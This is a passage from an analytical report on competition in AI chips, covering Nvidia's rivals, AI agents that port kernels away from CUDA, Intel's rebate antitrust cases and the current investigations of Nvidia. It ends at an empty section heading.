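Amazon uses its Trainium chips mainly for Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) reports that more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips train Claude in Amazon's Project Rainier. They are equivalent to about 335,000 H100s, so this project alone is large enough to recover a $3 billion design cost at the savings in the first row of the table.

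AMD had only about 5% of the market at the end of 2025, but it has since signed large contracts. Meta plans to buy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. Anthropic has agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts, twice its initial commitment to Nvidia. Microsoft is returning as a customer after dropping AMD's chips over unreliable memory and poor software. Most of this capacity has yet to arrive, and Meta and Anthropic could take less than the maximum.

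Meta already runs finished models on hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs and trains recommendation models on tens of thousands. Zhang and colleagues found that AMD's MI350X trained these models at 101% of the speed of Nvidia's B200 on average. However, Meta limited the B200 to 750 watts to cool it with air, while the MI350X used up to 1,000. At full power, the B200 would probably have been faster. AMD's chips also remained about 30% slower on one group of kernels for transformers, the type of model behind chatbots.

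Meta and Microsoft also design their own chips, but Epoch AI says they make far fewer than Google and Amazon, and it leaves these chips out of its totals. OpenAI expects to start using its first chip by the end of 2026.

### AI agents and the cost of leaving CUDA

The need to rewrite software kept customers with Nvidia, but AI coding agents can now do much of that work. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had cut the time needed to get one AI model's prompt processing running on AMD's MI355X chip from as much as 12 months to about three days (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). Claude wrote almost all of the kernels.

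Moving to AMD chips faster can matter more than lowering the engineering costs of the move. At $3.68 an hour, a chip that stands idle for a year loses its owner about $32,000 in rent, more than three times what the owner saved by choosing AMD. A chip that stands idle for three days loses $265. A company would do most of the work on a few test chips before the rest arrived, so a slow move would cost less than $32,000 a chip. But the company might have to order the chips a year before it knew how well they would run its models.

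Meta reports on more kernels and describes how its agents work. They measure how a kernel performs, search a library of known remedies, then write new versions and check their speed and results. One kernel ran half as fast on AMD's chip as on Nvidia's because many threads were trying to update the same numbers in memory. The agent rewrote it so that each group of threads added up its results before saving them. The new version ran 2.3 times as fast as the old one on AMD's chip, and 15–20% faster than the kernel ran on Nvidia's. Across dozens of kernels, the agents succeeded more than 80% of the time and cut development time to about a tenth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI agents have "fundamentally lowered the cost of switching".

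The paper has nearly 60 authors, including AMD engineers, so Meta still needed a large expert team to set up the system and prepare its library of remedies. Smaller companies can use some of the results, because Meta and AMD have added their improvements to widely used open-source software. Amazon offers similar help for Trainium. AWS's *Stop hand-tuning kernels* (2026) introduces agents that write, debug and measure Trainium kernels, meant to let programmers learn a new chip in days instead of months.

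Some specialists expect checking code to replace writing it as the obstacle. The Next Web quotes Bing Xu, whose chip-software company Nvidia bought, as calling verification "the biggest bottleneck". Chris Lattner, whose company Modular makes software for many kinds of chips, thinks the excitement about agents is overblown because production software needs so much tuning. Meta's agents already tune and check kernels automatically, so these objections now apply more to large systems than to single kernels.

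Agents also need GPUs to test their code, and Nvidia has far more of them to spare. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's own programmers have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia's have. But AMD publishes the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels, so agents can study and change them. Nvidia also uses agents to improve CUDA, but those improvements don't make switching away from it as hard as it used to be.

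### Who benefits from new competitors

Nvidia's high margins may shrink because they attract competitors. Google now offers customers the TPU, a chip it first built for its own use, AMD has won back customers, and AI agents are making it easier to switch away from Nvidia. Smaller companies can benefit from this competition without designing their own chips, by renting TPUs or AMD chips from a cloud company. Air Street Press argued in 2024 that near-monopolies in hardware rarely last.

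But so far, the best terms have gone to a few very large buyers. AMD has promised OpenAI and Meta the right to acquire its shares as they buy its chips. Shan and colleagues estimate that if the share price reaches $600 and both companies buy enough chips, the shares will be worth about 105% of what they pay for the chips. AMD's other shareholders would in effect bear the cost. Smaller buyers have no comparable deal. Nvidia can likewise offer discounts to customers that could design their own chips and keep prices high for everyone else.

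Competitors depend on the same manufacturer and memory makers as Nvidia, so they can add little to the world's total compute while memory and packaging are sold out. AMD dropped its plan to give each MI455X a second, slower pool of memory, probably because memory was scarce.

For now, the evidence fits the view that competition from Nvidia's rivals mainly helps the largest buyers. This could change once factories catch up with demand. AMD and Google would then have chips to spare and a reason to compete for smaller customers, and AI agents are making it easier for small companies, too, to move off Nvidia's software. Even then, foreign governments would still depend mostly on American companies.

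## Intel's dominance in PC processors and the antitrust cases against it

Intel once dominated PC processors much as Nvidia dominates AI chips. From 2002 to 2007 it sold at least 70% of the world's PC processors, and AMD was its only significant rival. Competition authorities in Japan, South Korea, Europe and the United States accused Intel of paying computer makers to limit AMD's sales. The European case is still in court.

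### How Intel became hard to avoid

In 1981 IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer. Other companies copied the IBM PC, and programmers wrote software for Intel's instruction set, which became known as x86. A computer with a different kind of processor couldn't run that software, so every new program strengthened Intel's position, much as CUDA later strengthened Nvidia's.

IBM refused to depend on a single chip supplier, so Intel licensed AMD to make Intel's early processors. Intel stopped sharing its designs in 1985, starting with the 386 processor. After years of lawsuits, AMD kept the right to make x86 processors but had to design them itself. Few other companies had a licence.

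Cleary Gottlieb's *Observations on the European Commission's Intel Decision* lists other barriers that the Commission identified, including the cost of research and factories and Intel's strong brand, which computer makers had to stock. Intel was also far larger than AMD, with revenue of $38.3 billion in 2007 compared with AMD's $6.0 billion. AMD lost $3.4 billion that year.

AMD nevertheless had some better products. Its Opteron server processor, released in 2003, beat Intel's Xeon in many tests. The European Commission's memo *Antitrust* (September 2009) quotes a Dell executive who told Intel in October 2004 that its chips left Dell with "slower, hotter products that cost more". Intel's staff called Opteron a "real threat" that year. Most of the payments at issue in the European case date from this period, when computer makers had good reason to buy from AMD.

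### What Intel paid for

The Commission accused Intel of giving rebates to companies that bought all or nearly all of their processors from Intel, and of paying computer makers to delay AMD-based products or restrict their sale. These payments became known as "naked restrictions" because their only purpose was to hold back a competitor's products.

| Company | Period | Condition, according to the Commission |
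|---|---|---|
| Dell | December 2002 – December 2005 | Buy only Intel processors |
| HP | November 2002 – May 2005 | Buy at least 95% of business-desktop processors from Intel |
| HP | November 2002 – May 2005 | Sell AMD business desktops only directly and to smaller companies, and delay their European launch by six months |
| NEC | October 2002 – November 2005 | Buy at least 80% of PC processors from Intel |
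| Acer | September 2003 – January 2004 | Delay an AMD notebook |
| Lenovo | June – December 2006 | Delay AMD notebooks |
| Lenovo | 2007 | Buy only Intel processors for notebooks |
| Media Saturn, a retailer | October 2002 – December 2007 | Sell only Intel-based PCs |

Many of these conditions were unwritten. Dell had no written rebate agreement, and HP's contract left out the 95% condition. Media Saturn's contract described the arrangement as non-exclusive, but the retailer told the Commission that Intel's lawyers had asked for this wording and that nothing had changed in practice.

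The payments mattered to Dell, which earned thin margins on its PCs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that Intel's payments for exclusivity made up 38% of Dell's operating income in its 2006 financial year and 76% in the following quarter. Dell then began to sell computers with AMD processors, and the payments fell sharply. In 2010, Dell paid $100 million to settle charges that it had hidden this source of income from investors.

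Intel denied excluding anyone. In a statement reproduced in European Sources Online's *Brussels fines Intel record $1.4bn*, it said that processors were improving, prices were falling and there had been "absolutely zero harm to consumers". Rebates are price cuts, so banning large companies from offering them could leave buyers paying more. Competition authorities therefore need a way to distinguish rebates that a capable rival could match from those it could not.

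### The as-efficient-competitor test

The Commission asked whether a rival with the same costs as Intel could have compensated a computer maker for the rebate lost by switching. This as-efficient-competitor test uses a hypothetical rival so that the law doesn't protect a company whose costs are too high.

Suppose a computer maker needs 10 million processors a year. Intel charges $100 for each processor and refunds $10 of that if the maker buys only from Intel, so the maker would pay Intel $900 million for all 10 million. Some of the maker's customers insist on Intel, and the maker redesigns only a few of its models at a time, so the most it could move to a rival within the year is 1 million processors, or 10% of its demand, which is called the contestable share.

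If the maker moved them, it would lose the rebate on the other 9 million processors and pay Intel $900 million for those alone. The rival would have to give its million processors away to leave the maker no worse off.

AMD offered HP a million free processors, but HP took only 160,000. According to *Antitrust* (2009), the European Commission press release announcing Intel's fine, HP would have lost more in Intel rebates by accepting them all than the free processors were worth.

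A buyer may lose only part of its rebate when it switches. Let r be the rebate as a share of Intel's price, a the fraction of it that the buyer would lose, and s the contestable share. The highest price the rival can charge, as a fraction of Intel's price before rebates, is

1 − (1 − a) × r − a × r / s

The last term is the lost rebate spread over the part of demand the rival could win. The smaller that part is, the more the rival must give up on each processor. With an Intel price of $100 and a 10% rebate, the rival's highest price is:

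| Contestable share | Buyer loses the whole rebate | Buyer loses half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$100 | −$5 |
| 10% | $0 | $45 |
| 20% | $50 | $70 |
| 30% | $67 | $78 |

A negative price means the rival would have to pay the buyer to take its processors. If a processor costs $40 to make and a rival could win 10% of demand, the rival would lose money on every sale when the buyer loses the whole rebate, but could compete when the buyer loses half of it.

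The Commission counted only the costs a company would avoid by not making the extra processors, which leaves out most research and factory construction. This favoured Intel, because counting fewer of a rival's costs makes the rival look more able to match a rebate.

The Commission then turned the calculation round and worked out the smallest share of a customer's demand that a rival would need to win:

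S = a × r / (1 − (1 − a) × r − c)

Here c is cost as a fraction of Intel's price. In the example, the rival needs 17% of the buyer's demand if the buyer loses the whole rebate and 9% if it loses half. If the contestable share is smaller than the share the rival needs, the rebate can exclude a rival as efficient as Intel.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 13 May 2009 COMP/37.990 Intel* (2009) notes that Intel's own economic consultant supplied the formula. Intel and the Commission disagreed about the numbers to put into it.

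Dell didn't know how much of its rebate Intel would withdraw if it bought processors from AMD. One internal presentation in 2003 estimated the loss at 25% if Dell used AMD processors only in cheap models and 50% if it used them more widely. In 2004 a Dell executive expected to get no rebate for at least three months. The Commission assumed Dell would lose half of it.

Intel replied that if Dell lost half of the rebate money, its percentage rebate would fall by less than half, because Dell would also be buying less from Intel. In Intel's example, a buyer received a $200 million rebate on $2 billion of purchases. If the buyer moved a fifth of those purchases to AMD and kept $100 million of the rebate, its percentage rebate would fall from 10% to 6.25%, a loss of 37.5%. Using 37.5% instead of 50% in the table would raise the rival's highest price from $70 to $75 at a contestable share of 20%.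 The Commission thought it unrealistic that Intel would go on paying rebates on processors that Dell had bought from AMD.

The Commission and Intel's consultant also disagreed about how far ahead computer makers looked. The Commission allowed one year at most, because Intel's rebate agreements rarely lasted longer and computer makers replaced their models several times a year. The consultant thought two years was more suitable for Dell and HP. If a rival can win 10% of demand in one year and 20% in two, the longer period raises its highest price in the first column from $0 to $50. Small changes in such assumptions can change the result, and they later determined the outcome of the case.

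### Penalties and settlements from 2005 to 2010

The Japan Fair Trade Commission acted first. In March 2005 it found that Intel had given rebates to five Japanese computer makers that agreed to buy all or 90% of their processors from Intel, or to use only Intel processors in certain product lines. The combined Japanese market share of AMD and a smaller rival, Transmeta, had fallen from about 24% in 2002 to 11% in 2003. Intel did not accept the findings but agreed to stop the practice, and it paid no fine.

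In June 2008, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined Intel about 26 billion won ($25 million), less than two days of Intel's profit, for giving Samsung and Trigem rebates on the condition that they not buy AMD processors.

The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009, more than eight years after AMD first complained. Reuters' *Intel slammed with $1.45 billion antitrust fine* (2009) put the fine at 4.15% of Intel's 2008 sales. It was also about 27% of Intel's profit that year, and the largest fine the Commission had imposed on a single company up to then. AMD received none of the money, which went to the European Union.

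AMD sued Intel in the United States in 2005, and in November 2009 Intel agreed to pay it $1.25 billion in a private settlement. Intel also accepted limits on its sales practices, while AMD dropped its lawsuits and withdrew its complaints to regulators. The companies signed a new patent licence that eased the earlier one's restrictions on AMD using other companies to make its processors. AMD had just separated from its own factories.

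The US Federal Trade Commission sued Intel in December 2009 and settled in August 2010. Intel paid no fine but agreed not to reward customers for buying only its chips or punish them for buying from others. The agency also alleged that Intel's compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into instructions for the processor, had made software run more slowly on AMD's chips. The settlement required Intel to tell programmers about such differences.

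Nvidia was one beneficiary, because its graphics chips connected to Intel's processors. The settlement required Intel to support PCI Express, the standard connection, for at least six years without limiting the performance of graphics chips. In January 2011 Intel also agreed to pay Nvidia $1.5 billion in instalments to end a separate dispute over licences.

New York's attorney general had brought a further case in November 2009. Intel settled it in 2012 for $6.5 million.

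### The European appeals

Intel appealed against the European fine, and the case has since moved between the European Union's General Court and the higher Court of Justice.

| Date | Decision | Fine afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | Commission fines Intel | €1.06 billion |
| June 2014 | General Court upholds the decision | €1.06 billion |
| September 2017 | Court of Justice orders a new examination | €1.06 billion, under review |
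| January 2022 | General Court rejects the findings on rebates and cancels the fine | None |
| September 2023 | Commission fines Intel again for the naked restrictions | €376.4 million |
| October 2024 | Court of Justice upholds the 2022 judgment | €376.4 million |
| December 2025 | General Court reduces the second fine | €237.1 million |

In 2014 the General Court held that a dominant company's exclusivity rebates restrict competition by their nature, so the Commission hadn't needed the as-efficient-competitor test. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2017, ruling that the General Court had to consider Intel's objections to the test because the Commission had run it. Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, lists other facts the Commission must examine, such as how dominant the company is, how much of the market the rebates cover and whether the company planned to exclude efficient rivals.

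In 2022, the General Court found errors in the Commission's calculations of both the contestable share and the value of the rebates. Oxera's *Intel and the AEC test* explains that for some customers the Commission had tested a single quarter without showing why the result applied to the whole period. The court cancelled the entire fine because it couldn't tell how much of it was for the rebates. It ruled that the Commission had failed to prove the rebates could exclude an efficient rival, but it did not find that they were harmless.

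Lawyers disagree about how much the law has changed. Steptoe's *Our take on Intel's billion dollar fine overturned* says the presumption that exclusivity rebates harm competition is over. Others think it holds until the dominant company produces evidence against it. Either way, the company can make the Commission analyse the effects of its rebates in detail by offering such evidence.

The findings about HP, Acer and Lenovo still stood. As Vogel & Vogel (2022) explain, the test doesn't apply to payments for delaying or restricting a rival's products. Such a payment has no price per processor that a rival could match, and its purpose is plain. The Commission therefore fined Intel again in 2023 for these payments alone. In December 2025 the General Court cut that fine by 37%, partly because the restrictions affected relatively few computers and partly because some of the restrictions were 12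 months apart (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Microprocessors market*, 2025).

Intel appealed again in February 2026, and the appeal is before the Court of Justice. The company has set aside $310 million for the fine, including interest and currency changes. The Commission accepted the reduction in the fine (Crofts, 2026, *Intel antitrust saga to continue as company appeals again*).

Intel is financially ahead so far in its dispute with the Commission. It got back the original €1.06 billion fine in February 2022. The Commission then paid it €515 million in interest, according to *Intel gets EUR515 million from EU Commission over annulled fine interest* (Crofts, 2025). The interest is more than twice the remaining fine, though Intel had been without the €1.06 billion for over 12 years.

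### AMD's decline and Intel's slow years

Intel regained the lead in July 2006 with its Core 2 processors, and AMD had no strong competing product for a decade. AMD's next server processor arrived late and with a fault, and its Bulldozer design of 2011 disappointed buyers. AMD's share of server processors fell from about 25% in 2006 to about 1% by 2017.

Intel's processors improved more and more slowly in these years. Hennessy and Patterson's 2018 lecture put the yearly gain in single-core speed at about 52% between 1986 and 2003, 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and 3% after that. Speed doubles in 20 months at 52% a year, but takes more than 20 years to double at 3%.

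Much of the improvement in processors had come from making transistors smaller. Intel introduced a new manufacturing process roughly every two years until its 14-nanometre process, which arrived late, in 2014. It had planned the next one, 10-nanometre, for 2016, but didn't sell processors made with it in large numbers until 2019. Its main desktop processors stayed on the 14-nanometre process until late 2021.

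The number of cores, which let a processor do several tasks at once, barely changed either. Intel sold its first four-core desktop processors in late 2006, and its best mainstream desktop processor still had four in January 2017. Customers who wanted eight had to buy from a more expensive line meant for workstations.

AMD returned in March 2017 with its Ryzen processors, which had eight cores at a mainstream price.

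| Processor | Released | Cores | Launch price | Price per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7-6900K | May 2016 | 8 | $1,089 | $136 |
| Intel Core i7-7700K | January 2017 | 4 | $339 | $85 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 1700 | March 2017 | 8 | $329 | $41 |
| Intel Core i7-8700K | October 2017 | 6 | $359 | $60 |
| Intel Core i9-9900K | October 2018 | 8 | $488 | $61 |

Intel's launch price for an eight-core desktop processor fell by 55% within two and a half years, though the older processor also had features for workstations. In October 2019 Intel priced a new 18-core processor at $979, half the price of a similar one released a year earlier. By 2025 AMD had more than a quarter of the server market.

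### Weak competition, factory trouble or physics?

Intel made all its processors in the table on its 14-nanometre process, so better factories can't explain the price cuts. It already sold eight-core processors while AMD was weak, and charged far more for them. Competition probably also hastened the addition of cores. Intel must have begun work on its six-core design before Ryzen went on sale, but it had known since 2015 that a new AMD design was coming.

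Gains in the speed of each core slowed for a different reason. Smaller transistors had stopped using proportionally less power, so raising the clock speed made every manufacturer's processors too hot. The first big drop in annual gains, from 52% to 23%, came around 2003, when AMD was at its strongest.

However, TSMC had a process comparable to Intel's 10-nanometre one in large-scale production in 2018, so physics doesn't explain why Intel fell behind. AMD used TSMC's process for desktop processors in July 2019, more than two years before Intel's main desktop line moved to 10 nanometres. Intel had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, instead of the usual twice as many, and too many of the resulting chips were defective. Bob Swan, then Intel's chief executive, admitted in 2019 that the goal had been too aggressive. The unusually hard target suggests that Intel had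 not stopped trying for lack of competition.

Intel's research spending is also evidence that its slowdown was not simply due to complacency. The budget rose from $5.9 billion in 2006 to $12.7 billion in 2016, although part of this went to products other than processors. In Goettler and Gordon's model, Intel innovates slightly faster without AMD, so the model would predict high research spending and high prices after AMD weakened. It would not predict such a sharp slowdown, but it does not account for manufacturing failures.

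Weak competition made Intel's factory trouble worse for buyers. Intel had tied its new processor designs to its 10-nanometre process, so delays to the process also held up the designs. It did not adapt one of them to the older process for desktop PCs until 2021. A stronger AMD might have forced it to do this sooner. Intel's customers did little at first to punish the delay, and its revenue rose from $55 billion in 2015 to $71 billion in 2018.

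Intel's history is evidence that a dominant supplier charges more, but only weak evidence that it innovates less. Progress suffered most when Intel, which most buyers depended on, made a technical mistake.

### Intel and Nvidia compared

| | Intel in PC processors | Nvidia in AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | Its own | TSMC's, which most rivals also use |
| Buyers | A few large computer makers, selling to hundreds of millions of users | A few cloud companies, many of which design chips |
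| Demand | Mostly replacement | Mostly additional chips |
| What keeps customers | x86 software, patents and brand | CUDA, chip links and scarce supply |
| Alleged conduct | Rebates for exclusivity, payments to delay rival products | Favouring loyal customers, tying products together |

Nvidia can't fall behind its rivals in manufacturing as Intel did, because most of them also use TSMC's factories. But those rivals can't come back as AMD did, either. AMD overtook Intel partly by moving to a manufacturer that was ahead, and Nvidia's rivals have no better factory to move to unless Intel or Samsung overtakes TSMC. According to Intel's *Annual Report 2025*, the company is now making PC processors with a new process, 18A, and also wants to make chips for other designers.

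Intel, like Nvidia, had few direct customers, so having only a few buyers doesn't alone protect them against a dominant supplier. Dell and HP were large, but they had no licence to make x86 processors, and Dell needed Intel's payments to meet its profit targets. In contrast, Google and Amazon can design their own chips, and their profits don't depend on payments from Nvidia.

The as-efficient-competitor test shows why this difference matters. If a buyer would lose its whole rebate by switching, an equally efficient rival can match a rebate of at most

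contestable share × gross margin

At a margin of 75%, a rival that could win only 10% of a buyer's orders could match a rebate of up to 7.5%. If the buyer could move 40% of its orders, the rival could match a rebate of up to 30%. Loyalty rebates would therefore be much less effective against a hyperscaler with its own chip than against a small cloud company whose customers all use CUDA. High margins also give an efficient rival more room to cut its price, so Nvidia would have to offer a larger rebate than Intel to exclude that rival.

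In a shortage, Nvidia would have little need for rebates. In the earlier example, buying 10,000 chips from AMD could cost a cloud company $725 million if Nvidia delivered the rest of its order three months late. That is $72,500 for each AMD chip, nearly twice the price of a B200, so the company would lose money even if AMD gave its chips away. A threat of late delivery could therefore exclude a rival more effectively than any rebate, and it wouldn't show up in prices. An authority would need evidence that Nvidia had delayed orders as a punishment, which would be hard to find while chips are scarce because Nvidia has to delay some orders anyway.

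Intel needed people to replace their PCs, which gave it a strong reason to improve its processors. But PC sales fell by more than a quarter between 2011 and 2017 as people kept their computers longer, and Intel still couldn't get its new manufacturing process to work. A similar problem at Nvidia would be harder to detect from its sales, because most of its customers are adding chips rather than replacing old ones.

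Nvidia's hold on its customers may also be easier to break than Intel's was. Companies needed a licence to sell x86 processors, but they don't need one to design AI chips, and AI agents are making it cheaper to move software from one chip to another.

### Why the cases came too late for the market

Intel's rebates to Dell, HP and NEC were over by the end of 2005, and Intel had the better processors again in 2006. When the Commission imposed its fine in 2009, AMD's main problem was its own products. By the time the Court of Justice ruled on the rebates in October 2024, Intel was struggling too. A week after the judgment, it reported a quarterly loss of $16.6 billion, its largest ever. In August 2025, the US government agreed to become a shareholder. Intel's revenue has since recovered to $16.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Intel, 2026), but that is about a seventh of Nvidia's current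 quarterly revenue.

The cases did have some effect. Intel and AMD reached a private settlement six months after the Commission's decision and a month before the American government sued, and the pressure of several investigations at once probably helped AMD get its terms. The $1.25 billion arrived when AMD was losing money, and the new licence made it easier for AMD to use outside factories, which became essential to its recovery. But AMD's customers did not come back until it had a competitive processor, more than seven years after the settlement.

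Authorities would have even less time to act in the market for AI chips. The Commission took five and a half years from AMD's second complaint, in 2003, to its decision. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year for that long, it would increase about 700-fold, so nearly all of it would have been added during the case. By then, customers would have chosen their software and data centres, and a rival that had missed those years of sales might have given up.

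Authorities can act faster. The Federal Trade Commission got binding promises from Intel within eight months of suing, by giving up any fine. The European Commission can also order a company to suspend a practice while it investigates, as it did with the chip company Broadcom's exclusivity terms in October 2019, four months after opening its case. Such orders suit conduct that a company can simply stop, such as using an exclusivity clause, but they carry a greater risk of error. The Commission spent years analysing Intel's rebates and still made mistakes serious enough to lose in court. An order based on a few months' work could forbid a discount that benefited buyers.

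## Antitrust investigations of Nvidia in Europe, Asia and the United States

As of early December 2026, competition authorities in France, China and the United States were investigating Nvidia, but none had reached a final decision. Regulators' clearest success against the company came in 2022, when American, British and European opposition led it to abandon its purchase of Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to much of the chip industry.

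### What an authority has to prove

To prove an abuse of dominance, an authority normally has to define a market, show that the company dominates it, identify abusive conduct and explain how that conduct harms competition.

Defining the market means asking what buyers would do if every seller of a product raised its price slightly, usually by 5–10%. If enough of them would switch to something else to make the increase unprofitable, the market has to include that alternative. With a price increase of x and a gross margin of m, both as fractions of the price, the increase stops paying once sellers lose more than

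x / (x + m)

of their sales. At Nvidia's margin of 75%, a 5% increase would be unprofitable if it drove away more than about 6% of GPU sales. If that many buyers would move to custom chips such as Google's TPU, those chips belong in the market, and Nvidia's share in late 2025 was 65.5% and not 89%.

Testing whether buyers would switch if Nvidia raised its price can mislead in both directions. A monopolist raises its price until buyers start to leave, so their willingness to switch may only show that the price is already too high. In a shortage, Nvidia could raise its price without losing sales even if good substitutes existed.

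American law allows a company to have a large market share and charge high prices. In *Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished power that a company gains or keeps by improper means from power it owes to a better product, business skill or luck. In *Trinko* (2004), the court reasoned that the chance to charge monopoly prices for a while encourages companies to innovate, much as Schumpeter had argued. The government therefore has to prove that Nvidia did something to exclude its rivals. European and Chinese authorities have more room to act:

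| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share that suggests dominance | No fixed figure, usually well above 50% | 50% | 50% |
| High prices alone | Legal | Illegal if unfair | Illegal if unfair |
| Who decides | A court, after the government sues | The authority, subject to appeal | The authority, subject to appeal |
| Maximum fine for abuse | None in a civil case, but courts can order changes or a break-up | 10% of worldwide sales | 10% of the previous year's sales |

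A share of 65.5% would therefore create a presumption of dominance in Europe and China, but whether it amounted to a monopoly would be open to dispute in the United States. The court that ruled against the Aluminum Company of America in 1945 considered a 90% share enough for a monopoly and doubted that 60% or 64% would be.

European authorities could also challenge Nvidia's prices. Under the Court of Justice's 1978 *United Brands* test, a price is abusive if it is excessive compared with cost and unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. Nvidia's B200 sells for nearly six times its estimated production cost, and it costs about 35% more per unit of computing power than AMD's MI355X. But such a case would be hard to win, because production cost excludes research spending and buyers may willingly pay more for Nvidia's software.

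### Where the cases stand

| Authority | Subject | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Suspected anticompetitive practices in graphics cards | French and EU competition law | Investigation nearly finished in July, no charges announced |
| European Commission | Sales of GPUs | Informal questions | No formal case announced |
| European Commission | Purchase of Run:ai | EU merger rules | Approval without conditions in December 2024 |
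| China | Mellanox purchase conditions and other conduct | Anti-Monopoly Law | Preliminary finding against Nvidia, final decision pending |
| US Justice Department | Sales practices, deals and investments | Mainly the Sherman Act | Investigation open, no lawsuit |
| US Justice Department | Groq licence | Merger-review rules | Formal request for information |
| US Justice Department | Purchase of Hugging Face | Clayton Act | Questions under way, deal not yet complete |
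| Britain, South Korea and Japan | Competition in AI | Market studies and information requests | No case against Nvidia announced |

### France's raid and its opinion on AI

In September 2023, French investigators raided a company that France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, suspected of anticompetitive practices in graphics cards. The authority did not name the company and stressed that a raid does not imply guilt, but the Wall Street Journal reported that it was Nvidia (cited in SiliconANGLE, 2023). The authority later confirmed that it was investigating Nvidia, and its president, Benoît Cœuré, said it would charge the company "if the investigation is fruitful" (Patton, 2024). The specific allegations are still not public, according to PYMNTS.

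In June 2024 the authority also published an opinion on competition in generative AI, which made no finding against Nvidia. Autorité de la concurrence's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024) lists price fixing, production restrictions, unfair contracts and discrimination only as "potential risks" from chip providers. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, is among the commentators who have mistaken the opinion for a finding, writing that the authority found Nvidia was probably abusing its dominance in these ways. In its summary of the opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence (2024) attributes the list to France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors, and considers it too early to draw firm conclusions about the relevant markets or any company's power in them. The English text of the full opinion (Autorité de la concurrence, 2025) names the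 organisations whose representatives the authority heard, and Nvidia is not among them.

The opinion still gives some idea of the authority's concerns, including the industry's dependence on CUDA and Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Nvidia's support for such customers has since grown, and LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that this financing could expose it to an antitrust suit. A loan guarantee that a cloud company gets only if it buys all its chips from Nvidia would work much like Intel's loyalty rebates. The opinion also cites a French law against abusing a customer's economic dependence, which applies even if the supplier isn't dominant. This law could help a small cloud company that has no realistic alternative to Nvidia.

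In July 2026 Umberto Berkani, the French antitrust authority's head of investigations, said the Nvidia inquiry was nearly over (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The investigators must either close the case or issue a statement of objections, which Nvidia could answer before the authority's board ruled, according to GDN Online. BTW Media's *Nvidia set to face French antitrust charges* notes that companies can avoid a fine by offering concessions. The maximum fine is 10% of annual worldwide sales. If Nvidia's sales held at their latest quarterly level for a year, that would be about $46 billion, or nine weeks' profit, though authorities rarely impose the maximum.

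### The European Commission, Britain, South Korea and Japan

Kirkwood reports that the European Commission began informally collecting views on GPU sales in 2023. In late 2024, Reuters reported that the Commission was also asking customers and rivals whether Nvidia bundled its products.

The European Commission's only recent decision on Nvidia concerned the company's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli firm whose software divides work among GPUs so that fewer stand idle. The deal was too small for automatic EU review, but Italy asked the Commission to examine it. The Commission found that Nvidia probably dominated the market for data-centre GPUs, but approved the deal because Run:ai was a minor supplier and customers had other software to choose from.

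Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review such a small deal in court. Even if Nvidia wins, European authorities will still be able to act under the Court of Justice's 2023 *Towercast* ruling. According to Mondaq, the ruling lets them challenge a completed merger that escaped review if it amounts to an abuse of dominance.

Britain's competition authority has studied AI without opening a case against Nvidia. Kirkwood reports that the authority found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Nvidia and five other large technology companies, and planned to monitor competition in AI chips. Britain had a larger role in the case over Nvidia's proposed $40 billion purchase of Arm, a chip designer. Like American and European authorities, it feared that Nvidia would restrict competitors' access to Arm's designs. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the purchase in December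 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later.

The OECD lists studies of generative AI by South Korea's competition authority in 2024 and Japan's in 2025. Nvidia has disclosed that South Korea asked it for information. On 4 December 2026, France hosted the G7's competition authorities at a meeting about the key inputs for AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

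### China's case over Mellanox

In 2020, Nvidia paid $7 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together. The European Commission had approved the deal without conditions, but China's State Administration for Market Regulation imposed seven and kept two secret. According to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* (2026), the other five cover bundling, supply, compatibility with other companies' products, open-source software and protection of information.

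One condition requires Nvidia to supply Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms. The American government later banned Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, so Nvidia may be unable to meet this condition without breaking American law.

China opened its investigation in December 2024 and preliminarily found nine months later that Nvidia had violated the Anti-Monopoly Law and the merger conditions. According to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026), Nvidia told investors that the findings concerned its compliance with American export controls, which required it to supply less powerful products to China. If that is the whole case, China is in effect punishing Nvidia for a decision the US government made.

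The White House announced in November 2025 that China would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade agreement, and Kirkwood wrote the next month that China had dropped its investigation of Nvidia. But a December 2026 Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews describes the final findings as still pending. Since April 2026, Nvidia has been able to ask the regulator to remove the conditions, but they remain binding until the regulator agrees.

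Nvidia may also have promised China to keep technology away from the United States. *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Nvidia's general counsel had disclosed such a promise in a closed interview. *To buy Mellanox, Nvidia made covert China deal* (Globes, 2026), citing CBS News, reports that Nvidia agreed to keep important Mellanox technology in Israel. Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the secret conditions. If the reports are right, China used merger control to protect its access to the technology two years before the United States restricted exports of AI chips.

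### The American investigations

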